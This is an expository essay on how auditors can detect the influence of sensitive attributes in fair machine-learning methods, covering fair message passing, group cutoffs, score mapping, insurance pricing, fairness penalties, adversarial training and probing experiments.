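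The first half of this distinction is useful. In the four-node example, an auditor could see the correction lower someone's probability from 0.800 to 0.792 without knowing why the MLP gave that person 0.800. The second half doesn't fit the formula, which subtracts one finished model's results from another's and contains nothing about the process in between. The paper leaves finding a way to interpret the influence "in a human-understandable way" to future work.

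### Switching the correction off

An auditor can turn off FMP's correction by setting $\lambda_f$ to zero. The clipping in step 4 then reduces every entry of $\mathbf{u}$ to zero, so step 5 changes nothing. The network still runs, using only the MLP and the averaging over neighbours, but it differs from the unconstrained model.

The reason is in the paper's training algorithm, although the paper doesn't discuss the problem. In each pass over the data, the program runs the MLP, applies the averaging and correction steps, measures the error of the corrected predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The correction therefore affects the weights through the error, and the MLP learns to work with the correction in place. This means FMP's weights also depend on the sensitive attribute, which is the objection to other methods in premise 3.

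Training could even work against the correction, because the training objective rewards only accuracy. If the correction lowers the scores of people in one group who really do have the positive label, the MLP can win back accuracy by giving that group higher scores to begin with, using proxies among the ordinary features. Turning the correction off would then expose a network that is more unequal than one that never had a correction. Here is how that might look, with invented numbers:

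| Model | Correction in training | Correction at prediction | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | On | On | 3 points |
| Switched-off | On | Off | 5 points |
| Unconstrained | Off | Off | 4 points |

An auditor who toggles the attribute would conclude that it reduced the gap by 2 points, when by the paper's definition it reduced the gap by 1. The auditor would instead underestimate the reduction if training with the correction left the weights less unequal than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can tell from the fair model alone which error has occurred.

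How much this matters depends on how strong the correction is. If it is as small as the printed formulas imply, it hardly disturbs training, but it also has little influence to find. A correction strong enough to close a real gap is also strong enough to change what the MLP learns.

Measuring the discrepancy would take little extra work. Jiang and colleagues already had an unconstrained version of their network, because $\lambda_f = 0$ was among the settings they tried. They could have taken the trained fair network, set $\lambda_f$ to zero at prediction time only, and compared it with the unconstrained version, but they report no such test.

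A developer could also avoid the problem by training the network without the correction and adding it afterwards, since the correction has no trainable weights. With the correction switched off, the network would then be exactly the unconstrained model, and FMP would meet the definition as far as the weights are concerned. Accuracy would probably drop somewhat, because the MLP would not have been trained with the correction in place.

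### Two rounds of correction

The appendix describes the correction as the last stage of the forward pass. In the experiments, however, the network averages and corrects twice, so people's corrected representations from the first round affect their neighbours' representations when the network averages again. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ also carries over, so the first round influences the strength of the second correction.

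This makes it unclear which input and output the auditor should compare. A simplified calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose the groups start with a gap of 1 between their average scores. If $\lambda_s = 1$ and averaging over neighbours alone keeps 90% of a gap, each round of averaging produces a gap equal to half the starting gap plus 0.45 times the current one. Suppose also that each correction removes a tenth of the gap it receives.

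| Stage | Gap with corrections on | Gap with corrections off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First averaging | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| First correction | 0.855 | 0.950 |
| Second averaging | 0.885 | 0.928 |
| Second correction | 0.796 | 0.928 |

The actual reduction, with the weights held fixed, is 0.131. Comparing the input and output of the final correction gives only 0.088, because this misses the first correction's lasting effect. Adding up both corrections gives 0.183, which is too high because it includes a part of the first correction that the second averaging undid.

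So premise 7 is wrong as stated for the network that Jiang and colleagues tested. A simple fix is for the auditor to run the whole network twice, once with both corrections on and once with both off, and compare the final predictions. This requires no retraining.

A network with a single correction at the end would be easier to read, but it may be worse. Kariotakis and Konar considered this choice for FairProp, which makes the groups' average representations equal after every round of averaging. A single correction at the end would make the averages just as equal, but it would shift everyone in a group by the same amount, regardless of their place in the graph. Correcting in every round instead finds the smoothest set of representations whose group averages are equal. In a simplified one-dimensional case, Kariotakis and Konar also found that correcting only at the end puts almost all of the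 loss in usefulness on the minority group. These are good reasons to correct in every round, but doing so conflicts with the aim of giving an auditor one step to inspect.

### Post-processing and second models

Jiang and colleagues say that post-processing methods, like the others, cannot meet their definition. This seems to conflict with the definition. Suppose the lender that requires a score of 0.60 from one group and 0.55 from the other previously required 0.58 from everyone. If the scoring model was built without the sensitive attribute, the scores with the old cutoff are the unconstrained model. An auditor with the scores can apply 0.58 to every applicant and list the decisions that change. Those changes are the influence the definition describes, and measuring them this way avoids the gap between switched-off and unconstrained models that affects FMP.

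The auditor does need the original scores and the old cutoff, but inspecting FMP's correction also requires intermediate numbers, namely its input and output. An auditor who saw only the finished model's "approve" or "refuse" would have neither set of numbers, so assuming such limited access doesn't support the paper's position. The two methods should be compared with the same access to intermediate numbers.

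An auditor could also get the same information from an opaque method. A developer who used a fairness penalty could train a second model without it and hand over both. The auditor would then run both models on the test data and subtract one set of outputs from the other, without needing the training data. This requires one more training run, which a developer who wanted to know how the penalty affected accuracy would already have done. The definition excludes this arrangement because it allows the auditor only the fair model, but that restriction comes from what the developer chooses to share and has little to do with where the attribute enters the calculation.

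FMP still has an advantage here, because auditors can produce the switched-off network themselves from the same weights that make the real decisions. If they were given a second model instead, they would have to trust that the developer trained it on the same data, with the same care, and without the attribute.

### The evidence offered

Jiang and colleagues support the transparency claim with a set of plots. For each of their three main datasets, they plotted the nodes' final representations, coloured by group, with and without use of the sensitive attribute, for FMP and several other fairness methods built on GCN. In every case the colours were more mixed when the method used the attribute.

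The mixing is evidence that all the methods make group membership harder to read from the representations, but it doesn't distinguish a transparent method from an opaque one. FMP is supposed to be transparent because its plots needed only forward passes, whereas the other methods needed a second training run. Yet the caption describes the plots for all the methods, including FMP, as "training with/without" the attribute, so it is unclear whether the FMP plots come from one trained network or two.

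The paper did not test FMP with auditors, and it reports no figure for the attribute's influence. A direct test would give some auditors an FMP network and others a network trained with a fairness penalty, and ask both groups which people's predictions had changed because of the attribute. The researchers could then check the answers against unconstrained models they had trained themselves. Without a test like this, the claim that FMP helps auditors is supported only by the paper's argument.

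Later researchers have mostly treated FMP as a competitor on accuracy and fairness. *FairGP* (2024), which proposes a different type of graph model, compares FMP with other methods on accuracy, AUC and two fairness gaps. It reports a demographic parity gap of 2.31 points for FMP on the Credit dataset, against 12.86 for GCN. Kariotakis and Konar criticize FMP over non-convexity and tuning, and they favor FairProp for its convergence, accuracy and smaller gaps. None of this concerns whether an auditor can read FMP's correction. FairProp, at least in its strictest version, arguably suits the transparency argument better than FMP does. Its adjustment for each person in a given round is the overall average representation minus the average for that person's group, so an auditor could recompute it by hand.

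### What an auditor can still do with FMP

FMP's correction is still easy to find and switch off. An auditor who has the network can run it with $\lambda_f$ at its normal value and again at zero, then list every person whose prediction changes. Both runs use the same weights, so none of the differences come from random variation between training runs. In that respect the comparison is cleaner than the one in the paper's definition, but it measures only the effect of using the attribute at prediction time, not any effect the attribute had on the weights.

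To reproduce the model's real predictions, the auditor needs the features, links and group membership of everyone in the graph, including the people whose records trained the model, but not the training labels. Jiang and colleagues divided the nodes of a single graph into training, validation and test sets, so people in the test set are linked to people in the training set. The averaging step uses neighbours' features, and the correction compares group averages over the whole graph, so running the network on the test nodes alone would change both.

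## Group thresholds and other corrections to a finished score

A rule with a different cutoff for each group leaves the model alone and changes only how the lender or employer uses its scores. It is the simplest fairness method that uses a sensitive attribute explicitly, and ten invented loan applicants are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a model without access to group membership has estimated each applicant's probability of repaying:

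| Rank within group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With a single cutoff of 0.50, the lender accepts four people from A and two from B, a demographic parity gap of 40 percentage points. With cutoffs of 0.65 for A and 0.40 for B, it accepts three from each and the gap is zero. Only two decisions change: the applicant in A who scored 0.60 is now rejected, and the applicant in B who scored 0.45 is accepted. If the scores are accurate, expected repayments fall from 4.25 to 4.10 of the six loans.

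Anyone with the scores, the groups and the cutoffs can work this out by hand. They can also see that someone who scores 0.50 would get a loan in group B but not in group A, which is the part of the rule people are most likely to object to.

Only two decisions changed, but group membership now determines the outcome for four of the ten applicants. Those with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 in A, and 0.55 and 0.45 in B, would get the opposite decision if they had the same score but belonged to the other group. The applicant with 0.55 gets a loan under both the old and new rules, so they don't appear in a list of changed decisions, but they would be refused under A's cutoff.

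Lipton and colleagues proved that group cutoffs are the most accurate way to reach a given demographic parity gap, and they point out that such cutoffs preserve the ranking within each group. Changing the cutoffs therefore rejects the lowest-scoring accepted members of one group and accepts the highest-scoring rejected members of the other. A lender can also choose cutoffs that reject nobody who was previously accepted. Cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.30 would accept four people from each group, but the lender would make two extra loans to people with repayment probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35.

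*Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025) lists better interpretability among the general advantages of correcting a model's outputs. This is clearly true of two fixed cutoffs, but other corrections to a finished score are harder to interpret, some much harder.

### Equalized odds and the coin flip

Demographic parity doesn't depend on who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that do. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate in each group among people who would repay. Equalized odds also requires this among people who would default.

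The correction uses only a person's score and group. The developer needs past outcomes to set it up, but aggregate statistics are enough, and nobody needs the applicants' other features. An auditor therefore needs far less data than for fair message passing, which requires information on everyone in the graph.

Suppose the people who would repay have scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 in A, and 0.70 and 0.45 in B. Cutoffs of 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B satisfy equal opportunity because they accept all five. But they also accept one of the two people in A who would default and one of the three in B, so they fail equalized odds. In this example, the only pairs of fixed cutoffs that satisfy equalized odds accept everyone or nobody.

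Hardt and colleagues' solution is to give a group two cutoffs and decide at random between them. Here is a version for the ten applicants:

| Group | Always accept | Accept by chance | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60 (40% chance each) | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55, 0.45 (60% chance each) | 0.35, 0.20 |

On average, this accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups.

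The rule still fits in a small table, and an auditor can calculate everyone's chance of a loan before and after the correction. But they can't reproduce the decisions without a record of the random draws. The person in A with 0.70 may be refused while the person with 0.60 gets a loan, purely by chance. Equal opportunity doesn't need random draws as long as the scores vary continuously, because one fixed cutoff per group can always satisfy it.

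Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They imagined a lender who profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds did badly because it requires the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the scores are least accurate.

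The rule that maximized profit also had a separate cutoff for each race, although it wasn't designed for fairness. So an auditor can't conclude from group cutoffs alone that someone is trying to close a gap, and has to check whom the cutoffs help.

Even that may not show what a correction is for. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In one, the original score uses race, or a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home, and the correction removes its influence. In the other, the score depends only on something like wealth, which determines the chance of repayment, and the correction adjusts scores by race to offset a difference in wealth between the groups. In both cases the correction subtracts 1 from every score in one group and adds 1 to every score in the other. An auditor could not tell from the scores, groups and outcomes whether the correction had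 removed racial profiling or introduced a form of affirmative action.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a correction using only the score and group is close to the best possible if the original score is too. But Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that correcting a predictor after training can be "highly suboptimal".

### Mapping scores to a common distribution

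Cutoffs only help with yes-or-no decisions. If the output is a salary or an interest rate, the developer has to correct the number itself. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out the most accurate way to do this while giving every group the same distribution of predictions:

$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big)$$

Here $f(x,s)$ is the original score of a person with features $x$ in group $s$. The function $F_s$ converts this score to a rank, the share of the person's own group who score no higher. $Q_{s'}$ gives the score at that rank in group $s'$, and $p_{s'}$ is that group's share of the population. The corrected score is a weighted average of the scores that people of the same rank have in each group. The resulting distribution, called a Wasserstein barycentre, is the common distribution that the groups can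 reach with the least movement of scores, measured by squared distance.

With equal groups, the ten applicants' scores become:

| Rank within group | Score in A | Score in B | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.300 |

A single cutoff of 0.50 now accepts the same six people as the cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.40 did. Any other cutoff would also accept equal numbers from the two groups.

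Each correction is simple to explain. The third-ranked people in A and B scored 0.70 and 0.45, so both now get 0.575. Chzhen and colleagues apply this interpretation to salaries, saying that two candidates with the same rank in their own groups should be paid the same. Someone who rejects that principle will not find the result fair, but they can see what they disagree with.

The mapping is harder to audit than a pair of cutoffs, though. It changes all ten scores but only two decisions, and the auditor needs a sorted list of scores for each group instead of two numbers. In Chzhen and colleagues' method, the original score already uses group membership as an input, so comparing scores before and after the mapping shows the effect of the mapping but not the whole effect of the attribute.

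The method also involves some randomness. Ranks are ambiguous when people have the same score, so Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny random number to each score to break ties. They suggest a maximum of about 0.00001, which is usually harmless. But if a tenth of a group had exactly the same score, the random numbers would spread these people across a tenth of the ranks, and their corrected scores could differ noticeably.

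For yes-or-no decisions, Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, recommend minimising the absolute movement of scores instead of the squared movement. This changes the fewest decisions on average if the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With two groups of different sizes, it also makes the correction easier to follow, because the larger group keeps its scores and only the smaller group's scores move to match.

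Among more recent versions, *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) imposes parity only on the tails of the distribution, which would leave more people's scores unchanged. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) constructs a separate common distribution for each level of another variable, so an auditor would need a list for every combination of group and level, with fewer people in each.

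Some corrections have no rule for individuals. One of Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues' methods finds new probabilities for everyone in a batch together, keeping them as close as possible to the originals while limiting their correlation with the sensitive attribute. Their other method swaps individual decisions until the gap is small enough. Both leave a clear record of whose results changed. But the reason a particular person's result changed depends partly on who else was in the batch, and the same applicant could get a different result in another batch.

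### Averaging the attribute out

Insurance researchers have developed a correction meant to stop other inputs from acting as proxies for the sensitive attribute, rather than to close gaps between groups. The insurer trains a model with the sensitive attribute as an input. To price a policy, it runs the model once for each value of the attribute and takes a weighted average of the results, with the same averaging weights for everyone.

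Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind and illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, describe their own procedure as essentially the same, with a fuller mathematical justification. If $\mu(x,d)$ is the model's prediction for someone with features $x$ and attribute $d$, the price is

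$$h(x) = \sum_d P(d)\,\mu(x,d)$$

where $P(d)$ is the share of all policyholders with attribute $d$. A model trained without the attribute produces almost the same formula, but with $P(d \mid x)$, the share among people with features $x$, in place of $P(d)$. So the model charges people partly for the group that their features suggest.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented health insurance data, in which women claim more often than men. The table gives the claim rates.

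| | Women | Men | Gender ignored | Gender averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Women make up 85% of smokers but 45% of all policyholders. If the insurer ignores gender, smokers pay 0.229, which is close to the 0.241 rate for women who smoke because most smokers are women. Weighting the rates for female and male smokers by each gender's share of all policyholders gives 0.448 × 0.241 + 0.552 × 0.167, or about 0.200. The difference between smokers and non-smokers falls from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the apparent cost of smoking was a difference between women and men.

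The effect also occurs in real data. According to City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), the same researchers found that standard models applied to a motor insurance portfolio would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

Averaging out the sensitive attribute does not produce demographic parity. In the smoking example, women would still pay 0.192 on average and men 0.185, because more women smoke and smokers claim more. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, argue that this is appropriate. They give an example in which the sensitive attribute has no bearing on claims once the other features are known, yet the obvious price still fails demographic parity and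 equalized odds.

The arithmetic is easy to check, and the insurer can set the price without knowing the customer's gender, but it does need to choose the weights. If it uses the overall shares of men and women, the premiums in the example would cover 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. Raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% makes up the shortfall, and an auditor can see that adjustment too.

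The auditor cannot directly see the influence that Jiang and colleagues defined, which compares the fair model with one that never used the attribute. For smokers, that means comparing 0.200 with 0.229, and the second number does not appear in the price calculation. With one feature and two genders, an auditor can recover it from test data by averaging 0.241 and 0.167 with weights of 85% and 15%, but with hundreds of features, they would have to train another model to estimate the weights.

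Some of the predictions being averaged may also have no data to support them. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a customer with a degree from a girls' college. The formula requires the expected claims of a man with the same degree, and there are no such men in the data.

Still, the averaging step works with any model. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues used a neural network that produces one price for each value of the attribute. It is hard to explain how the network arrives at those prices, but a reader can still compare each one with their average.

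### Explicit use without a separable step

When a model uses a sensitive attribute openly but not in a final correction to the score, the attribute's effect can still be hard to find. In the simplest case, a developer adds group membership as another input.

Adding a term for group membership doesn't make a linear model harder to read. Suppose a model adds up points for income and debt, adds 0.25 for members of group B, and accepts anyone with a total of at least 0.65. This is the same as requiring 0.40 points from income and debt for group B and 0.65 for everyone else. An auditor can subtract the 0.25 and see who would lose a loan, although the other weights might have been different if the model had been trained without group membership.

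In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on all the others. Belonging to group B might raise one applicant's score by 0.10 and lower another's by 0.03. An auditor can switch the group input for each applicant and record how the score changes, but can't remove the effect by subtracting a single number or going back to an earlier score computed without group membership.

Training a separate model for each group uses the attribute even more openly. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) argue for this in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. If a high value of some feature always means repayment in the majority group and default in the minority group, a linear model that ignores group membership does best by getting the whole majority right and the whole minority wrong. Adding group membership as an input doesn't solve the problem, because it only shifts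 the score up or down, while the feature keeps the same weight for everyone. No such model can do better than chance on both groups at once, but two separate models can classify everyone correctly.

In Dwork and colleagues' method, the developer trains several candidate models for each group, which accept different numbers of people. They then choose the combination with the lowest joint loss, a formula that might, for example, add the errors to a penalty for accepting different numbers from each group. The developer has to write down how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference between groups, which makes the method more open. In tests on 47 datasets, with a yes-or-no feature standing in for the sensitive attribute, the method improved performance on many datasets and reduced it on far fewer.

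Dwork and colleagues warn that a badly chosen joint loss could make the method a tool for discrimination, and that some jurisdictions forbid treating groups differently in this way for decisions such as hiring. They also see no obvious point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups.

How easy the result is to interpret depends on the type of model. If the models are linear with ten features each, a reader can compare their weights one by one. That doesn't work for two deep networks, because a given weight in one need not do the same job as the corresponding weight in the other. An auditor could run an applicant through both networks and get scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The gap shows that group membership matters for that person, but not why, or what score they would have received if the developer had never separated the groups. Finding that score requires training a third network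 on everyone.

Using a sensitive attribute explicitly and keeping the correction as a separate step give an auditor different tests. Explicit use lets the auditor check what would happen to the same person in another group, which is as easy with a separate deep network for each group as with a separate cutoff. A separate correction step lets the auditor compare results before and after the correction, and Jiang and colleagues' case for transparency relies on this comparison. The comparison doesn't require explicit use. Karvonen and Marks's correction for résumé screening never receives a candidate's race or gender, but it can also be switched off and on. Much of the clarity that people credit to using a sensitive attribute openly therefore comes from keeping the correction separate.

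## Sensitive attributes encoded in trained weights

Most fairness methods that act during training leave no separate correction step to switch off. The developer changes what the training program rewards, and the sensitive attribute's influence ends up spread across the weights. Jiang and colleagues argued that, with these methods, an auditor can't find that influence without retraining the model. Experiments on trained networks support part of that argument, but researchers have also found much of the influence without retraining the fair model.

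### How a fairness penalty changes the weights

A typical penalty takes the gap between two groups' average predictions and squares it. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested this version:

$$R = \Big(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0} p_i\Big)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for person $i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. The program multiplies $R$ by a strength $\lambda$ and adds the product to the ordinary error.

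To lower $R$, the program needs its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. Write $G$ for the gap inside the brackets. For a weight $w_k$ that multiplies feature $x_k$ just before the output, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_k} = 2G\,\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{s=1}\big[p(1-p)\,x_k\big] - \operatorname{mean}_{s=0}\big[p(1-p)\,x_k\big]\Big)$$

The weight moves in the opposite direction, so features more common in the favoured group lose weight and features more common in the other group gain it. The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in Jiang and colleagues' fair message passing (FMP), but FMP adjusts each person's representation according to their group, while the penalty adjusts weights that everyone shares.

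Take the four people from the FMP example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 in group A and 0.5 and 0.3 in group B. Suppose that one feature records whether a person lives in the city centre, and that everyone does except the person with 0.5. The gradient for that feature's weight is 2 × 0.3 × (0.200 − 0.105), or 0.057. If the strength and the step size multiply to 1, the weight falls by 0.057. Changing only this weight gives:

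| Person | Group | City centre | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| 2 | A | Yes | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| 3 | B | No | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | B | Yes | 0.300 | 0.288 |

The gap narrows from 0.300 to about 0.294. But person 4's probability falls, even though they are in the group the penalty is supposed to help, because they share an address with the other group. FMP raised the same person's probability to 0.313.

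After thousands of training steps, the weight on living in the city centre might be 0.21. Nobody can tell from that number how much the penalty contributed, because the ordinary error also changed the weight at every step. In a deep network, the gradient also reaches the earlier layers, which compute the features, so training can produce features that separate the groups even if the developer supplied none.

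### How adversarial training differs

A penalty on the gap between groups' average predictions does not limit how much the network's internal representations encode about group membership, as long as those averages match. Adversarial training can target the representations directly. The developer trains a second classifier, the adversary, to guess the sensitive attribute from the representations, and trains the main network to make those guesses fail.

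In the version that Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested, an encoder $h$ turns an input $x$ into a representation, and a classifier $c$ predicts the label $y$ from it. The adversary learns to lower its own error $L(adv(h(x)), z)$ in guessing the attribute $z$. The encoder and classifier learn to minimise

$$L\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big) - \lambda\,L\big(adv(h(x)),\,z\big)$$

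so they benefit when the adversary does badly. In practice, one extra layer between the encoder and the adversary does this. It leaves numbers unchanged in the forward pass, but it multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back to the encoder. The developer discards the adversary after training, and the finished model never needs the attribute.

An adversary can also work from the final prediction instead of a hidden layer. Wan and colleagues explain that such an adversary promotes demographic parity if it receives only the prediction, and equalized odds if it also receives the true label. In one application to predicting reoffending, adversarial training cut the racial gap in false positive rates from 0.05 to 0.01 and the gap in false negative rates from 0.27 to 0.02, with no clear loss of accuracy.

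Those figures describe outputs. To find out what information remains in a hidden layer, researchers use a simple classifier called a probe. They freeze the model, record its internal representation of each person, and train the probe to predict the sensitive attribute from that representation. They then measure the probe's accuracy on people who were not in its training data.

Elazar and Goldberg ran this check on networks trained on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels were estimates based on the writer's location and words. The groups were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

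| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

During training, the adversary did no better than chance, so a developer watching its accuracy would have concluded that the information was gone. Yet a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same tweets, recovered some of it in every case. For race in the emoji task, its accuracy was even higher (59.7%) on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Larger adversaries, heavier weighting and several adversaries at once each helped somewhat, but none removed all of the information.

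A likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the probe trains on a fixed one. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that predict age, where adversarial training made the other attributes harder to recover but didn't remove them.

### Hair length as a substitute for sex

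Lipton and colleagues trained the group-blind model that favoured long hair on simulated data. They generated 2,000 people, about half of them women, and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. The company's old policy was to hire on work experience alone, and the chance of being hired was about 5% with 9 years, 50% with 10.2 years and 99% with 12. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so these probabilities imply that the company hired roughly 55% of men and 15% of women.

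Each person also had a hair length, drawn from a distribution with an average of 17.5 for one sex and about 7.8 for the other. (The printed formulas give the long-haired group more work experience, which contradicts the text, so one of them probably has the groups reversed.)

Lipton and colleagues trained the group-blind model with a published method that limits the correlation between sex and the model's score. An unconstrained model would hire everyone above a certain level of experience, regardless of hair length. The group-blind model also used hair length, so longer hair could make up for missing years of work. It hired women at about 105% of the rate for men. But the benefit went to people with long hair, including some men, and the model rejected some experienced, short-haired women who had been almost certain of a job under the old policy.

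The line's slope is easy to see in a plot of two features, but a real model might spread the same trade-off over hundreds of features, none as obviously irrelevant as hair.

Lipton and colleagues found a milder version in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, submitted over 11 years. Admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's training labels to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The group-blind method still changed 43 students in the test half from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

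### A stronger penalty can make gender easier to detect

Hair length is a crude proxy for gender, but photographs of faces reveal gender almost perfectly. When inputs reveal a sensitive attribute this well, a network can close the gap between groups by inferring each person's group and treating the groups differently. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice.

They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. They chose nine of the labels, including "male", "young", "smiling" and "attractive", and used each as the label to predict, with each of the other eight as the sensitive attribute, for a total of 72 pairs. Some pairs are artificial, such as those that treat smiling as the sensitive attribute. For each pair, they trained a standard image network 12 times, with penalty strengths from 0 to 30. They then trained a probe to predict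 the sensitive attribute from the network's last layer.

Kendall's rank correlation between penalty strength and probe accuracy was positive for 71 of the 72 label pairs, and statistically significant for 62 of them. A positive correlation means that, of any two networks trained on the same pair of labels, the one with the stronger penalty tended to give the more accurate probe. The one negative correlation was not significant. When the networks predicted "attractive" with "male" as the sensitive attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

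Making the outputs more equal usually made the sensitive attribute easier to read inside the network. The penalty applies only to the outputs, and Lipton and colleagues had proved that using a separate cutoff for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given gap between groups. A network that can detect gender can imitate those cutoffs, which lowers its training loss.

Lohaus and colleagues found similar patterns with a smaller network, with a second dataset of faces labelled by race and gender, and with a method that changes the training labels. A variant of the penalty gave fewer significant results.

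In Lohaus and colleagues' plots of the last layer, men and women were mixed together in the unconstrained network and formed largely separate clusters in the fair one. Jiang and colleagues' plots look like the reverse, with groups becoming more mixed under every fairness method. Differences in the data and networks may explain the disagreement. The plots also reduce hundreds or thousands of numbers to two, so a probe may still easily separate groups that look mixed. Jiang and colleagues' plots are therefore weak evidence that the attribute had become harder to recover.

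### The two-headed model

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether a network uses gender, Lohaus and colleagues built a second one that does so by design and checked whether the two made the same decisions.

This network has two outputs, or "heads", that share the same last layer. One head, $f$, predicts the label, and the other, $g$, predicts the sensitive attribute as a number close to 0 or 1. Training includes no fairness penalty. Afterwards, the researchers combine the heads:

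$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\,g(x) + a_2$$

The prediction is positive when $F(x)$ is above zero. If $a_1$ is 1.2 and $a_2$ is −0.5, someone with $g = 1$ needs an $f$ score above −0.7, while someone with $g = 0$ needs a score above 0.5. Each group therefore has its own cutoff, but the network predicts the group from the photograph.

Lohaus and colleagues then looked for values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that would make $F$ reproduce the decisions of a network trained with the penalty. With "attractive" as the label and "male" as the sensitive attribute, adjusting these two numbers was enough, at every penalty strength, to make $F$ agree with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network trained from different random starting weights did.

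Conversely, subtracting a multiple of $g$ and a constant from the penalised network's score reproduced the unconstrained network's decisions roughly as closely as training another unconstrained network would. The match was somewhat worse for the smaller network on this task and for some of the fairest models.

The researchers used the imitation to run a swap test. For each person in the test set, they replaced $g(x)$ with the median value for the other group, left $f(x)$ alone, and checked whether the decision changed. In the example above, the prediction for a person with an $f$ score of −0.3 and a $g$ of 1 would change from positive to negative.

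For the fairest networks predicting "attractive", up to about 30% of people got a different decision, compared with about 7% after retraining with a new random seed. The share of changed decisions rose steadily with the strength of the penalty, and reached about 35% with the label-changing method. Decisions changed from negative to positive in only one group and from positive to negative only in the other, as one would expect if the network applied a different cutoff to each group.

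The 30% counts people whose result depends on their apparent gender, including those who would have got the same result without the penalty, so it is not the share of decisions that the penalty changed. The swap also takes place in the imitation, so the result applies to the penalised network only as far as the two agree. Because retraining alone changes some decisions, Lohaus and colleagues say they can't conclude that gender decided any one person's outcome. With "smiling" as the label, the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the test was inconclusive.

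They found this result for some methods on some datasets, and argue from it that some fair networks may be unlawful in the US, which is a separate question. They don't expect it to hold for fair representation learning, which covers methods that try to remove the attribute from the representation, including adversarial training on a hidden layer. Those methods work directly against the separation of groups in the last layer, although they might leave it in earlier ones. Elazar and Goldberg's probes suggest that the removal is often incomplete, but even incomplete removal is the opposite of what the penalty did.

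Sensitive attributes are also unusually easy to detect from faces. In the admissions data, the other features barely revealed gender, so no network could have sorted people by gender with 98% accuracy. A penalty applied to that data is more likely to act as it did with hair length, helping or hurting people according to which gender they resemble.

### What it took to find the encoding

These experiments support the case for explicit use in one respect. Gender was not among the penalised network's inputs, and no weight was labelled "gender", so nobody could have discovered the role of gender by reading the inputs or weights. The researchers had to train other models to find it, whereas an auditor could read group cutoffs directly from the rule.

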